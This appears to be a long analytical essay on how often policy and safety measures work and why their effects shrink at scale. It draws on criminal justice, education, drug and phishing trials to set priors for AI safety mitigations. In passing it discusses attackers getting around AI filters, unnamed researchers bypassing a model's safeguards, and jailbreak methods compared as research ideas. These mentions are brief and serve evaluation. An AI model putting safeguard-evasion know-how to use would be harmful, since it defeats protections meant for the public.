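The Minneapolis arrest experiment that Rossi cited suggests that a program can work in one city and fail in the next for reasons other than differences between the cities. In each of 314 domestic assault cases in the early 1980s, officers there were randomly assigned to arrest the suspect, order one person to leave, or advise the couple. Over the next six months, arrest cut repeat offending by about half. Three television networks reported the finding, and a federal task force recommended that police make arrest their preferred response. A 1989 survey suggested that the experiment had helped persuade over a third of the responding police departments to favor arrest.

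The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, then funded six follow-up experiments in other cities. Researchers completed five, and the published results conflicted. Across those five and the Minneapolis experiment, arrested suspects reoffended less in three and more in the other three.

*The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* (Maxwell, Garner and Fagan, 2001) pooled 4,032 cases from the five follow-ups, using the same definitions throughout. According to the victims, 36% of the arrested men offended again, compared with 48% of the others, a reduction of a quarter. Police records showed a statistically insignificant reduction of only 4% to 10%, depending on the measure. The larger reduction is less certain than it looks, because interviewers reached only 63% of the victims after about six months.

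The size of the effect didn't differ significantly between the five cities, so chance and inconsistent measurement may explain much of the apparent conflict. The simplest reading is that the Minneapolis estimate was too high from the start. A trial that small was unlikely to detect a modest effect. For example, if officers arrested about 100 of the suspects and a fifth of the other 200 or so reoffended, arrest would have had to cut reoffending by about 9 percentage points, or nearly half, for the difference to be significant.

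### Project HOPE: a large effect under one judge

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, is harder to classify. Under ordinary probation, a person can commit many violations before a judge sends them to jail for months. HOPE used frequent random drug tests and immediately punished each violation with a few days in jail. In a randomized trial, it greatly reduced drug use and time spent incarcerated. The program also fit the fashionable theory that people respond more to small, immediate penalties than to large, distant ones. Stevenson recounts that about 160 places had adopted it within a few years.

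Researchers then ran a trial with 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional* (2018) reports that police rearrested 40% of the HOPE group and 44% of the control group, who were on ordinary probation. Courts revoked probation for 25% of the HOPE group and 22% of the control group, and reconvicted 28% and 26%, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. HOPE did make people more likely to keep their appointments. In the HOPE group, 30% missed one, compared with 44% of the control group.

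With this many participants, a 4-point gap in rearrests is compatible with a true effect between about 9 points fewer and 1 point more. The trial therefore rules out a large reduction in rearrests, but a modest one remains possible.

Poor delivery is an obvious possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. The staff believed in the program and expected it to succeed. According to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's database of program ratings, every site met a 60% standard on at least 9 of 11 key elements. But 60% seems lenient for a program meant to make punishment certain, and some sites did not hold hearings quickly.

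Others credit the original success to the judge who created HOPE. That judge later took part in another experiment in Hawaii, with people awaiting trial. Stevenson reports that participants failed 21% to 30% fewer drug tests and had 41% fewer arrests on new charges, but their total arrests and days in jail did not fall. The judge may well have mattered, but not enough to reproduce the original results.

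The comparison group may have changed too. A program's effect shrinks wherever the alternative is better, as with Head Start. The researchers who ran the four-site trial stressed that anyone considering HOPE should look at how probation already works in their area.

### Kenya: the same contract under two employers

A real decline is easiest to identify when researchers test the original program and the expanded one at the same time. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, did this with contract teachers, whom schools hire for a fixed term and pay much less than civil servants. Trials in several countries had found that these teachers raise test scores at low cost. This may be because they work harder to get their contracts renewed.

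Researchers randomly assigned 192 Kenyan schools to three groups of 64. One group received a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, one received a teacher on an identical contract through the government, and one received none. The charity's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, three times the simple average of 0.06 in the British and American education trials. The government's teachers had no detectable effect. Both programs were part of the same experiment, so a lucky estimate in an earlier trial can't explain the difference.

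The teachers' characteristics explained little of it. The government made fewer monitoring visits and paid its teachers later, and scores improved less where pay was late. Bold and colleagues also blame politics. Four months into the experiment, the Ministry of Education hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs at union wages for all of them. Teachers in the government's half of the experiment were not part of this dispute, but they seem to have concluded that their jobs no longer depended on their performance. If so, the program lost the incentive that made it work, even though the contracts had not changed. The evidence for this explanation is tentative, but a small pilot could not have revealed the problem, because a few dozen low-paid teachers would not have worried the union.

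The government also didn't adopt the most effective version of the program nationally. Scores rose by 0.4 standard deviations where teachers earned more and parents had training in how to oversee them, although only 16 schools tried this combination.

Bold and colleagues don't conclude that governments always fail when they expand a program, and they point to large deworming campaigns that grew out of a successful trial. Deworming pills probably keep more of their effect in wide use than teaching contracts do, because a pill contains the same drug whoever hands it out.

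### What changes as a program grows

The economist John List calls the loss of effect at scale a "voltage drop". In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), he traces it to five causes. Sometimes the trial result was a false positive and the program never worked. In other cases, the program reaches people unlike those in the trial, it depends on an ingredient that nobody can supply in bulk, its spread has side effects, or its costs grow faster than its benefits.

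The people who take part in a trial are often the easiest to help. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) combines 123 nudge trials and two large trials of messages encouraging COVID-19 vaccination. Nudges tended to have smaller effects on people who were unlikely to act without one than on people who were already fairly likely to act. If a program starts with willing volunteers and then expands to everyone else, its average effect should therefore fall, even if it works as well as before for each kind of person.

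Skilled staff are often in short supply. Becoming a Man, a Chicago program, taught teenagers to think before reacting. In its first trials it cut arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50%, but Stevenson notes that the effect on later groups was close to zero. The researchers suspect that the program could not find enough good counselors as it grew.

Side effects can undo a program that works well for each participant. Stevenson gives the example of vouchers that help poor families move to richer neighborhoods. A neighborhood stays the same if a few families move in, but thousands of families would change it, and the benefits of living there may change too.

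Rising costs can make a program a bad use of money even if it works as well as before. They can also lead whoever runs it to switch to something cheaper, as with the nudges that went from personal contact to email.

Trials can also overstate an effect by measuring too narrow an outcome. *Scaling Nudges* found smaller effects when researchers defined the outcome more broadly, because a broad measure accounts for substitution. For example, if a pharmacy's reminder brings in 100 extra people for vaccinations, but 60 of them would otherwise have gone to another pharmacy, a trial that uses only the first pharmacy's records will show an increase of 100 when only 40 more people were vaccinated.

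### Which mechanisms need human recipients?

Some of these mechanisms depend on how the people a program serves think and behave. A nudge works only on someone who can be persuaded, and the Kenyan contract depended on teachers believing in its terms. A classifier that blocks a model's answer doesn't have to motivate anyone. It also avoids the problem that Becoming a Man had with its counselors, because every copy of a classifier is identical. This is a good reason to expect poor delivery to weaken software-only measures less.

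A classifier's effect may still shrink, because people choose its settings and decide which conversations it covers. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in filtering shows that they can get this wrong. Organizational rules are more vulnerable to shrinking effects because they apply to a company's own employees. A rule that requires a safety test before each release could lose its effect, much as the Kenyan contract did, if staff come to believe that nobody will delay a release over a bad result.

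Selection can inflate a first result even when the test involves no human subjects and no journal. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, each of which catches 80% of harmful requests, and tests each on a fresh set of 200. By chance alone, the best version will probably score about 85%. If the developer releases that version and announces its score, the filter will seem to get about 5 points worse in use, although it hasn't changed. Readers can partly correct for this if the developer reports how many versions it tried, or the developer can test the winner again on new requests.

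The comparison problem from HOPE also applies to AI safety mitigations. If a model without other safeguards gives 100 harmful answers in a test, a filter that catches 80% of them prevents 80. If refusal training has already cut the number to 10, the same filter prevents only 8. It may well prevent fewer, because the requests that get past the training could also be the hardest for the filter to recognize.

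Substitution does involve people, but they are the people the measure is meant to stop. If an attacker switches from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, a test on Fable 5 alone will count this as a success. Attackers also get more opportunities to study a filter as more products adopt it. Most social programs don't face opponents like this. Former prisoners may drop out of a job training course, but they have no reason to search for its weaknesses and share them.

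## How far do developers overestimate their own measures?

A developer can overestimate a measure before anyone tests it, and can then run an evaluation that exaggerates its effect. To correct for the first error, a reader who has only a forecast needs to know how accurate similar forecasts have been. Correcting for the second requires knowing who ran a favorable evaluation and what they measured.

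### What staff expected from job training

In 2011, Turkey's national employment agency gave about 250,000 unemployed people vocational training in subjects such as accounting and welding, in courses that lasted about three months on average. *The Impact of Vocational Training for the Unemployed* (Hirshleifer, McKenzie and colleagues, 2014) evaluated 130 courses that had more applicants than places. A computer randomly selected 3,001 applicants for places and put the other 2,901 in a control group.

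The researchers asked 51 of the agency's employees how much the training would raise the employment rate. They also asked the applicants to estimate their chance of having a job in a year, with and without a place on the course. On average, the staff expected a gain of 24.3 percentage points and the applicants expected 32.4. The actual gain was about 2 points and was not statistically significant. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval, 4.4 points, is less than a fifth of what the staff expected.

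The applicants understood the job market fairly well. They put their chance of finding work without the training at 31%, and 36% of the control group found work. But they misjudged the effect of the course, which is much harder to observe. About 38% of trainees had a job a year later, so the staff could have met thousands of successful graduates. Without a control group, they could not have known that nearly all of these people would have found work anyway.

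The applicants' two forecasts imply that about 63% of trainees would end up in work. Following up a few hundred graduates would have shown that the true figure was much lower.

An error this large can reverse a decision. Each trainee cost the government about $1,600. If the staff had been right, the government would have paid about $6,700 for each additional person in work. The researchers estimated a gain of 1.9 percentage points for people who completed a course, which puts the cost at about $85,000. The courses did improve trainees' chances of getting a formal job (one covered by social security), but this gain disappeared within three years.

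### Are experts always too optimistic?

The Turkish staff were forecasting the results of a program they ran themselves. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, put a more neutral question to 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, recruited mostly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They described hypothetical programs, such as one that pays poor families to send their children to school, and said 90% of children were already enrolled. Each person then assigned probabilities to the possible effects on enrollment.

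Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they were less familiar with the programs. Vivalt and Coville compared the guesses to 36 studies of real cash programs. The studies' estimates between 0 and 10 points averaged 4.4, and the policymakers' guesses had a similar distribution. If those studies are accurate, the researchers expected too little. But each policymaker was too sure of their own guess.

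Vivalt and Coville then showed people new results that were 2 points above or below what they had expected. People generally moved further toward good news than toward bad news, though the size of this bias depends on which answers the analysis includes. They also paid too little attention to how precise a result was. In a simulation based on these biases, a typical person who reads six studies expects an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence justifies 4.1. This error is small compared with the Turkish one, so biased reading of evidence seems to explain only a little of the optimism there, and a lack of evidence is a more likely cause.

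The largest collection of forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask people to predict a study's results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed the platform's first 100 projects, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. Expertise in the field didn't make people more accurate, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

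*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reports five studies in which 640 professional behavioral scientists predicted the results of experiments. They did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse.

These findings are compatible because an expert can rank programs correctly and still overestimate their effects. Suppose that three programs have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, and an expert forecasts 6, 8 and 10. The expert's ranking is correct, but a forecast of zero would be closer to the truth for all three. An expert's forecast can therefore help decide which measure to test first, even when it is too inaccurate to replace the test.

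The error does not always come from wanting a measure to succeed. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory, some with only the internet and some with AI models as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast how many participants in each group would complete all three core tasks. The forecasters included experts in virology or biosecurity and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

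| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial measured a danger rather than a mitigation, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. But it is still informative about forecasting. Most of the forecasters had no obvious stake in AI helping the novices, yet they expected a large effect and the trial found none. People may find it easier to imagine how an intervention would work than all the ways it could change nothing. The superforecasters came closest, but the groups were small and the differences between them are uncertain.

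### When developers run the evaluation

Even the results of completed trials depend on who ran them. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used data from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database that screens education studies for quality. They found substantially larger average effects in studies that a program's developer carried out or paid for than in independent ones, a pattern known as the developer effect. The Clearinghouse had already reviewed the studies' methods, so a sound design doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the effect.

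A review that EdCentral summarizes covers 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes from the same database. On average, effects were larger on tests written by the program's developer or by the researchers who ran the study than on independent tests, even after the reviewers adjusted for study quality and program features.

Developers can overestimate their own measures without being dishonest. For example, the developer of a reading program that teaches 50 science words might test pupils on those words. Pupils in the program will do much better than a control group that never saw the list. They may do no better on a general reading test. Both results are correct, but a school that wants better readers needs the general test result.

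Multisystemic Therapy is the best-known example outside education. Therapists work intensively with the families of young offenders, mostly in their homes. Its originator, the psychologist Scott Henggeler, and close collaborators such as Charles Borduin led the early favorable trials in the United States. In 2018, Fonagy and colleagues published an independent trial with 684 families in England, in which the therapy was no better than the usual services at keeping young people from being placed outside their homes. The early results could still be right, because the English trial had different therapists and families, and its comparison services may have been better than those in the American trials.

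### Bias, better delivery or missing failures?

Wolf and colleagues report evidence that the programs developers evaluated "were not simply more effective" (abstract in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Research Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, 2021). This counts against one innocent explanation of the developer effect, that developers pay to evaluate their best programs. At least three other explanations remain, and more than one of them may be right.

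The originator may deliver the program better, because people who invented a therapy know which parts are essential and can choose and supervise the therapists themselves. The larger effect would then be real, but a buyer who can't hire the originator wouldn't get it. The Kenyan contract teachers raised test scores when a charity employed them but not when the government did, which shows how much the organization in charge can matter.

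Developers may also leave disappointing trials unpublished, since they have even more reason than academics to do so. Suppose a program has a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and the developer commissions five trials, each with a standard error of 0.10. The best of the five will show an effect of about 0.17 on average. If the developer publishes only that one, readers will typically see an effect more than three times the true one, even if every evaluator did honest work.

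Finally, the evaluation itself may be biased by the choice of test, comparison group or pupils to exclude. The evidence on developer-made tests supports this explanation most directly. If the same pupils take a developer's test and an independent one, they have had the same teaching for both, so better delivery can't explain a gap between the scores.

The data don't show how much of the developer effect comes from delivery and how much from measurement. A trial could separate the two by having the originator deliver the program at half of the sites and an ordinary agency deliver it at the other half, with both the originator and an outside team measuring the results at every site. Delivery would explain part of the effect if the originator's sites did better on the outside team's measures, and measurement would explain part of it if the originator's measures showed larger effects than the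 outside team's at every site.

If a company's own test of an AI filter gives a much better result than an outside test, differences in delivery are a weaker explanation than in other fields, because every copy of the filter is the same. The company probably used easier attacks or published its best result, which would improve the reported result without making the filter protect anyone better.

### Feedback or modesty?

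Some people forecast the effects of their own measures well. The nudge practitioners predicted an average effect of 1.95 percentage points, when the true average was 1.4, while academics predicted 4.0. The practitioners had a stake in the nudges' success, so self-interest doesn't always produce wild forecasts, but they had also seen their own unpublished failures.

Staff at the Turkish agency had far more contact with their program than most academics have with a nudge, but they had never seen what happened to similar people who didn't get a place. The nudge units were also experienced, but unlike the agency staff, they had been running randomized trials. This suggests that the best way to correct optimism is to regularly compare what people expected with what a good test found.

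Developers can't reliably correct their forecasts just by being more modest, because nobody knows how modest to be. To be accurate, the Turkish staff would have had to divide their forecast by about 12, the academics by nearly 3, and the nudge practitioners by only 1.4. Someone who divided every forecast by 3 would still have been much too optimistic about the training courses and too pessimistic about the practitioners' nudges. The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends combining several people's forecasts, shrinking them toward realistic benchmarks, and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. This is good advice, but it requires a record of past forecasts and results.

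The evidence that feedback makes forecasts more accurate is only suggestive. The nudge practitioners may already have been cautious people, or they may have known better than academics how little a government email changes behavior. Repeated forecasting alone doesn't seem to be enough, either. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate, but repeat forecasters in general were not. And if people learn less from bad news than from good, as Vivalt and Coville found, feedback will correct their optimism more slowly than it should.

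An organization that runs many trials could test whether feedback improves forecasts. It would show a random half of its project leaders a list of past forecasts and their results, including every failure, and would only warn the other half that people tend to be too optimistic. Both groups would then forecast the next 20 trials. The warning might lower all of the second group's forecasts by a similar amount. If feedback works as the nudge evidence suggests, the first group should also get better at telling which measures deserve a low forecast.

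### What feedback do AI developers get?

AI developers get fast feedback on some failures. Amazon researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and Anthropic almost certainly heard about it. But this feedback is incomplete, because attackers who find a bypass have good reason to keep it secret. A developer may get no feedback at all on whether a safeguard prevented any harm. Like the Turkish agency, it can count apparent successes without knowing how many would have ended well anyway.

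A large AI company, like a nudge unit, can see every internal test, including those of the training methods and filters it abandoned. Its staff may therefore be better forecasters than outsiders who read only the published successes. But this feedback comes from the company's own tests. The 99% figure for Fable 5's new classifier, for example, came from Anthropic itself, though government testers also tried the safeguards. People who see hundreds of such results may learn to predict the next internal score very accurately and still have little idea how the measure will do against an attacker who has never seen the test.

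Predicting which AI research ideas will work seems to be hard, even for experts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 specialists in language AI read descriptions of pairs of research ideas, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model, and predicted which idea in each pair would score better on a set of benchmarks. There were 45 difficult pairs, and each prediction combined the views of five experts, who together spent over 45 minutes on it. The predictions were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. A language model trained on the results of earlier research was right 64% of the time, although some of that gap may be luck because there were only 45 pairs.

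*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models, with 8 billion parameters, on thousands of pairs of ideas labeled with the winner. The small models then predicted winners better than frontier models did, even though the frontier models presumably knew much more about AI. This fits the idea that feedback matters more than expertise, at least for machines.

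Choosing the better of two ideas is easier in one respect than forecasting a mitigation, because the choice can be right even if both ideas are useless. A developer has to predict how much a measure will reduce harm and whether that will be enough. None of these studies had AI developers forecast the results of independent tests of their own mitigations, so we can't use them to decide whether to divide a company's expectations by 1.4 or by 12.

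## Which other fields resemble AI safety, and how often do their measures work?

There is no record of how AI developers' forecasts turn out, so a prior for a new mitigation has to come from another field, and it depends heavily on which field is chosen. About one in ten rigorously tested social programs has a useful effect, and roughly one in fifteen drug programs that reach human trials ends in approval. In publicly funded trials, slightly more than half of new treatments beat the old ones. Seat belts almost halve the risk of death for people in the front seats of a car.

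A safety measure belongs to many groups with different success rates, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. A new classifier that blocks questions about toxins, for example, is a content filter, a security measure, a piece of software and the product of a particular company. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every leading interpretation of probability faces some form of the problem, so treating a prior as a personal degree of belief does not avoid it. On his view, probabilities are always relative to a description. The classifier has one chance of success as a content filter and another as a security measure, and there is no single true chance beyond these, but the developer still has to decide which one to act on.

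The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. Most narrow classes of AI mitigations are too small to provide them, so we must use broader ones.

### The outside view

Even a developer who knows a safety measure well can learn from how similar measures worked in other fields. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes an internal approach to forecasting, which studies the details of the plan, from an external approach, which looks at how similar plans turned out. Later writers call these the inside view and the outside view.

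The inside view tends to produce optimism because a plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely. A builder finishes on time only if no supplier is late, no workers strike and the weather stays normal. Similarly, if a filter could fail in ten independent ways, from a new attack to a careless change of settings, and each has a 5% chance, a developer who considers them one at a time will dismiss each as unlikely. But the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. The outside view doesn't require a list of possible failures, because the record of past failures already includes kinds that nobody predicted.

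According to Kahneman and Tversky, people underestimate time and cost even when they face a penalty for it, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. They also thought that close involvement with a project makes it seem unique and leads people to ignore the record of similar ones. If so, the people who know a mitigation best are the most likely to neglect its base rate.

Kahneman and Tversky expected base rates to prevent completely unrealistic forecasts, but they did not promise accuracy and noted that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. They also suggested comparing projects that seem to have nothing in common by changing the quantity being forecast. For example, a forecaster can compare a new aircraft with a new computer by the percentage each goes over budget, even though their costs are hard to compare. For mitigations, a forecaster could ask what fraction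 of the effect in a first test will remain in wide use, a question that makes sense for a filter, a drug or a checklist.

### Five features to compare

A field can resemble AI safety in some ways and differ in others. Five features seem likely to affect how often measures work:

- *People or artifact*: whether the measure has to change what people do, or changes a device or a piece of software.
- *Adversary*: whether somebody studies the measure and looks for a way around it.
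- *Speed of feedback*: whether developers learn in days or in years that a measure has failed.
- *Observability*: whether they can see the outcome they care about, or only a stand-in for it.
- *Comparison*: whether the measure competes with nothing or with something that already works well.

AI mitigations also differ from one another on these features. A filter against bioweapons has to withstand an adversary and prevent an outcome that almost never occurs, while a measure that stops a chatbot from giving careless medical advice has no adversary, and its developers have plenty of cases to learn from.

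### Drugs

Drug companies keep unusually complete records. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials look for the first good evidence that it works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline, covers 10,954 programs between 2014 and 2023, each testing one drug for one disease.

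| Stage | Share of programs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 55.0% |
| Regulatory review | 91.8% |
| All four stages | 6.7% |

The last figure is the product of the other four. It approximates the share of drugs that have a sufficient effect, because a regulator has to accept the evidence for a specific claim. But it understates how many drugs work, since companies often drop a drug because they don't expect it to sell.

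Even within this one field, the rate depends heavily on the reference class. It is 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases. It also changes over time. Earlier counts from the same database put the overall rate at 10.4%, then 9.6%, then 7.9%. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* found that the rate fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013, then recovered.

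A falling success rate can reflect better early testing. Success in Phase I drug trials dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor attributes this to companies enrolling more patients, rather than healthy volunteers, and looking for early signs that a drug works. They now abandon weak drugs before paying for a large trial. Similarly, an AI company that rejects most of its filters in internal tests may be doing better than one that rejects none.

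Phase II is the hardest stage because a drug that looked good in the laboratory now has to help patients. Better design tools don't seem to have changed this yet. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) reports that small companies' AI-enabled programs had a 75% success rate in Phase I, well above that of comparable programs without AI, but did about as well as those programs in Phase II. That would still bring more drugs through both phases, but there were few AI-enabled programs, and too few had finished Phase III to analyze.

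Other medical trials seem to give a much more encouraging rate. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) combined 743 publicly funded trials covering 297,744 patients. It used only complete series of trials, including unpublished ones, so it is much less likely than most reviews to leave out failures. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, but few did much better. On average, the new treatments improved the main outcome by roughly 10% and survival by 5%, in relative terms.

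This rate is higher than 6.7% for two reasons. The measures in these trials had already passed several tests that eliminated many weak candidates, and any advantage, however small, counted as doing better.

Medical ethics also helps to keep the rate near half. Doctors may randomize patients only if they are unsure which treatment is better. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that most patients and doctors would refuse to take part in a trial if researchers could be 80% sure that the new treatment would win. AI developers don't face this restriction, so they can run tests that they are almost certain to pass, or release a measure without testing it. Because the medical success rate depends partly on this rule, it has little bearing on AI safety.

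The developer effect appears here too. In an earlier analysis of published trials, which Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, new treatments came out ahead in 74% of company-funded trials and 56% of those funded by governments and nonprofits.

Drug development is a fairly good comparison for training methods meant to make a model behave better. In both cases, developers intervene in a complicated system that nobody fully understands, and a measure that improves a laboratory score can still fail in use. One main difference is that drug trials take years, which makes failure expensive. The other is that bacteria and tumors evolve resistance only through blind selection, whereas a model might study a test and find a way around it.

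### Features on websites

Web companies test ideas much faster. Their A/B tests are randomized trials that compare a changed version of a product with the current one. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects companies' estimates of the share of ideas that improve the company's main measure of success. The rate was 33% at Microsoft as a whole, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. These figures are rough because the companies count in different ways.

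In the Microsoft experiments that Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) describe, only a third of ideas had a significant positive effect. Another third made no significant difference, and the last third made things significantly worse. People who knew the product well had proposed these ideas, and engineers had built them expecting them to help.

That share of harmful ideas is much higher than in the education trials, where only 3% of results were significantly negative. Statistical power may be one reason. A popular website can test an idea on millions of users and detect a tiny loss, whereas a typical education trial would report the same loss as a null result. Some of the many null results for social programs may therefore hide small harms, and a small test of an AI filter may miss small harms too.

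The lower rates at Bing and Airbnb search also fit the explanation that some of Stevenson's critics gave for crime programs. Engineers have tuned these products for years and have probably made most of the easy improvements. If that is why their rates are lower, a younger field such as AI safety should have a higher success rate for a while.

These companies can tolerate low success rates because a failed test costs little and a rare success can pay for all the failures. Large companies start more than 100 new variants every business day. One change at Bing raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, and nobody had appreciated the idea's value before the test.

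An AI developer can also use A/B tests to find common, visible problems. If a new classifier blocks too many harmless questions, a test will show it within days. A/B tests are much less useful against rare misuse. Web experiments also rarely involve an opponent, and their outcomes, such as purchases, are easy to count.

### A checklist in the operating room

Hospital safety measures, like an AI company's rules for releasing a model, depend on staff following them. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. At three points in an operation, the team pauses to confirm basics such as the patient's identity and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. After the hospitals adopted it, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

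Ontario then promoted the checklist across the province. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted it. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. These are relative reductions of 8% and 1%, compared with 47% and 36% in the pilot.

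Neither study was randomized, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected both results. Ontario's hospitals also started with a death rate half that of the pilot hospitals, some of which were in poor countries, so there were probably fewer deaths for the checklist to prevent. It is also easier for a hospital to make its staff complete a form than to make them talk to each other. The Ontario data rule out anything like a halving of deaths but are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20%, which would be well worth having.

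The surgical checklist may still work where hospitals introduce it carefully. When two Norwegian hospitals phased it in across their surgical departments in random order, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. An AI company that requires a safety review before each release should likewise expect the results to depend on how carefully it introduces the review.

### Training staff to spot phishing

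Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organizations send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Phishing defense is relevant to AI safety because its measures face intelligent opponents.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months, the staff received ten different fake phishing emails. Four groups got different kinds of lessons when they clicked, and a control group saw only an error page. Averaged over the ten emails, trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a statistically significant but very small difference.

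Attackers could easily make up for a difference of that size. In the control group, 1.6% of people clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy, so switching to a better email helps an attacker far more than training helps the hospital. Attackers can also email many people. About 14% of untrained and 12% of trained staff clicked on the average email in the trial. If 20 people receive such an email and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it. By the definitions used for AI mitigations, this training has some effect but is not sufficient to support any claim that it keeps attackers out.

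Earlier laboratory studies had been much more favorable. Their participants were volunteers who had come to learn, and in one study they spent 15 minutes on the training. In the hospital, over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed the lesson in only 24% of sessions. Only people who clicked saw a lesson, so most of the staff learned nothing from any given email.

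Ho and colleagues discuss three earlier randomized studies of phishing training in real workplaces. One found that training made people more likely to click, one found no significant difference, and one found a small improvement, though a simple warning email worked just as well. Counting the hospital trial, two of the four studies found a small benefit and none found a large one. Four studies are too few for a reliable base rate, but they give little reason for optimism about phishing training.

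Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began to require physical security keys. A security key works because the employee no longer has to notice the deception. It checks the address of the website, so an employee who believes a fake login page is real still can't log in to it. The mechanism is clear, but the evidence is a company's report about its own measure, not a trial.

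### Seat belts

Some engineered protections work so well that their effect is clear without a sophisticated trial. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that lap-and-shoulder belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by 45%. Researchers can measure this by studying crashes in which one person in the front wore a belt and the other didn't, because the car and its speed were the same for both.

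Seat belts have nearly every advantage on the list of features. They restrain a body by force, and a collision doesn't adapt to them. Engineers can crash-test cars with dummies as often as they like, then check the results against thousands of real accidents. But seat belts protect only people who wear them. In the early 1980s, about one in seven Americans in front seats did, and it took laws and campaigns to raise that to about nine in ten.

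Seat belts are famous because they worked, so an optimist about AI safety can't cite them to show that engineering succeeds where social programs fail. They show how large an effect can be when the conditions are right, but not how often that happens. To calculate a base rate, we would need a list of all the protective devices that engineers proposed, including the forgotten ones.

### What AI developers can do that doctors can't

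An AI developer can come very close to giving the same patient two treatments from the same starting point, which a doctor can't do. The developer can copy a model, apply a new training method to one copy, and give both copies the same 10,000 prompts. Since the copies were identical beforehand, there are no prior differences between groups to average out, and each extra prompt costs almost nothing. Many of the social trials had too few participants to detect modest effects, a problem AI developers can usually avoid by running more prompts.

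Cheap tests also let a developer try many ideas before releasing one. If each idea has a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, a developer who tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. Released measures can therefore have a high base rate of success even when most ideas fail. This is probably the best reason to set a higher prior for AI mitigations than for social programs, which governments often adopt after one pilot or none.

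Researchers can also examine the computations inside a model that lead to an answer. They can't yet interpret most of what they find, but the developer of a safety measure may still learn why it failed, which is often impossible for a criminologist whose trial finds no effect.

All this assumes that a filter's test score is a good guide to how it performs against real attackers. If it is a poor guide, trying more filters and choosing the top scorer mostly increases how far the chosen filter falls short of its score.

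### Where AI is harder

The first reason for a lower prior is that attackers adapt. A drug that works this year will usually work next year, but a filter's performance depends partly on attackers, who keep using whatever gets past it. The phishing trial was lenient in this respect, because its ten emails were written in advance and nobody improved them after seeing which failed.

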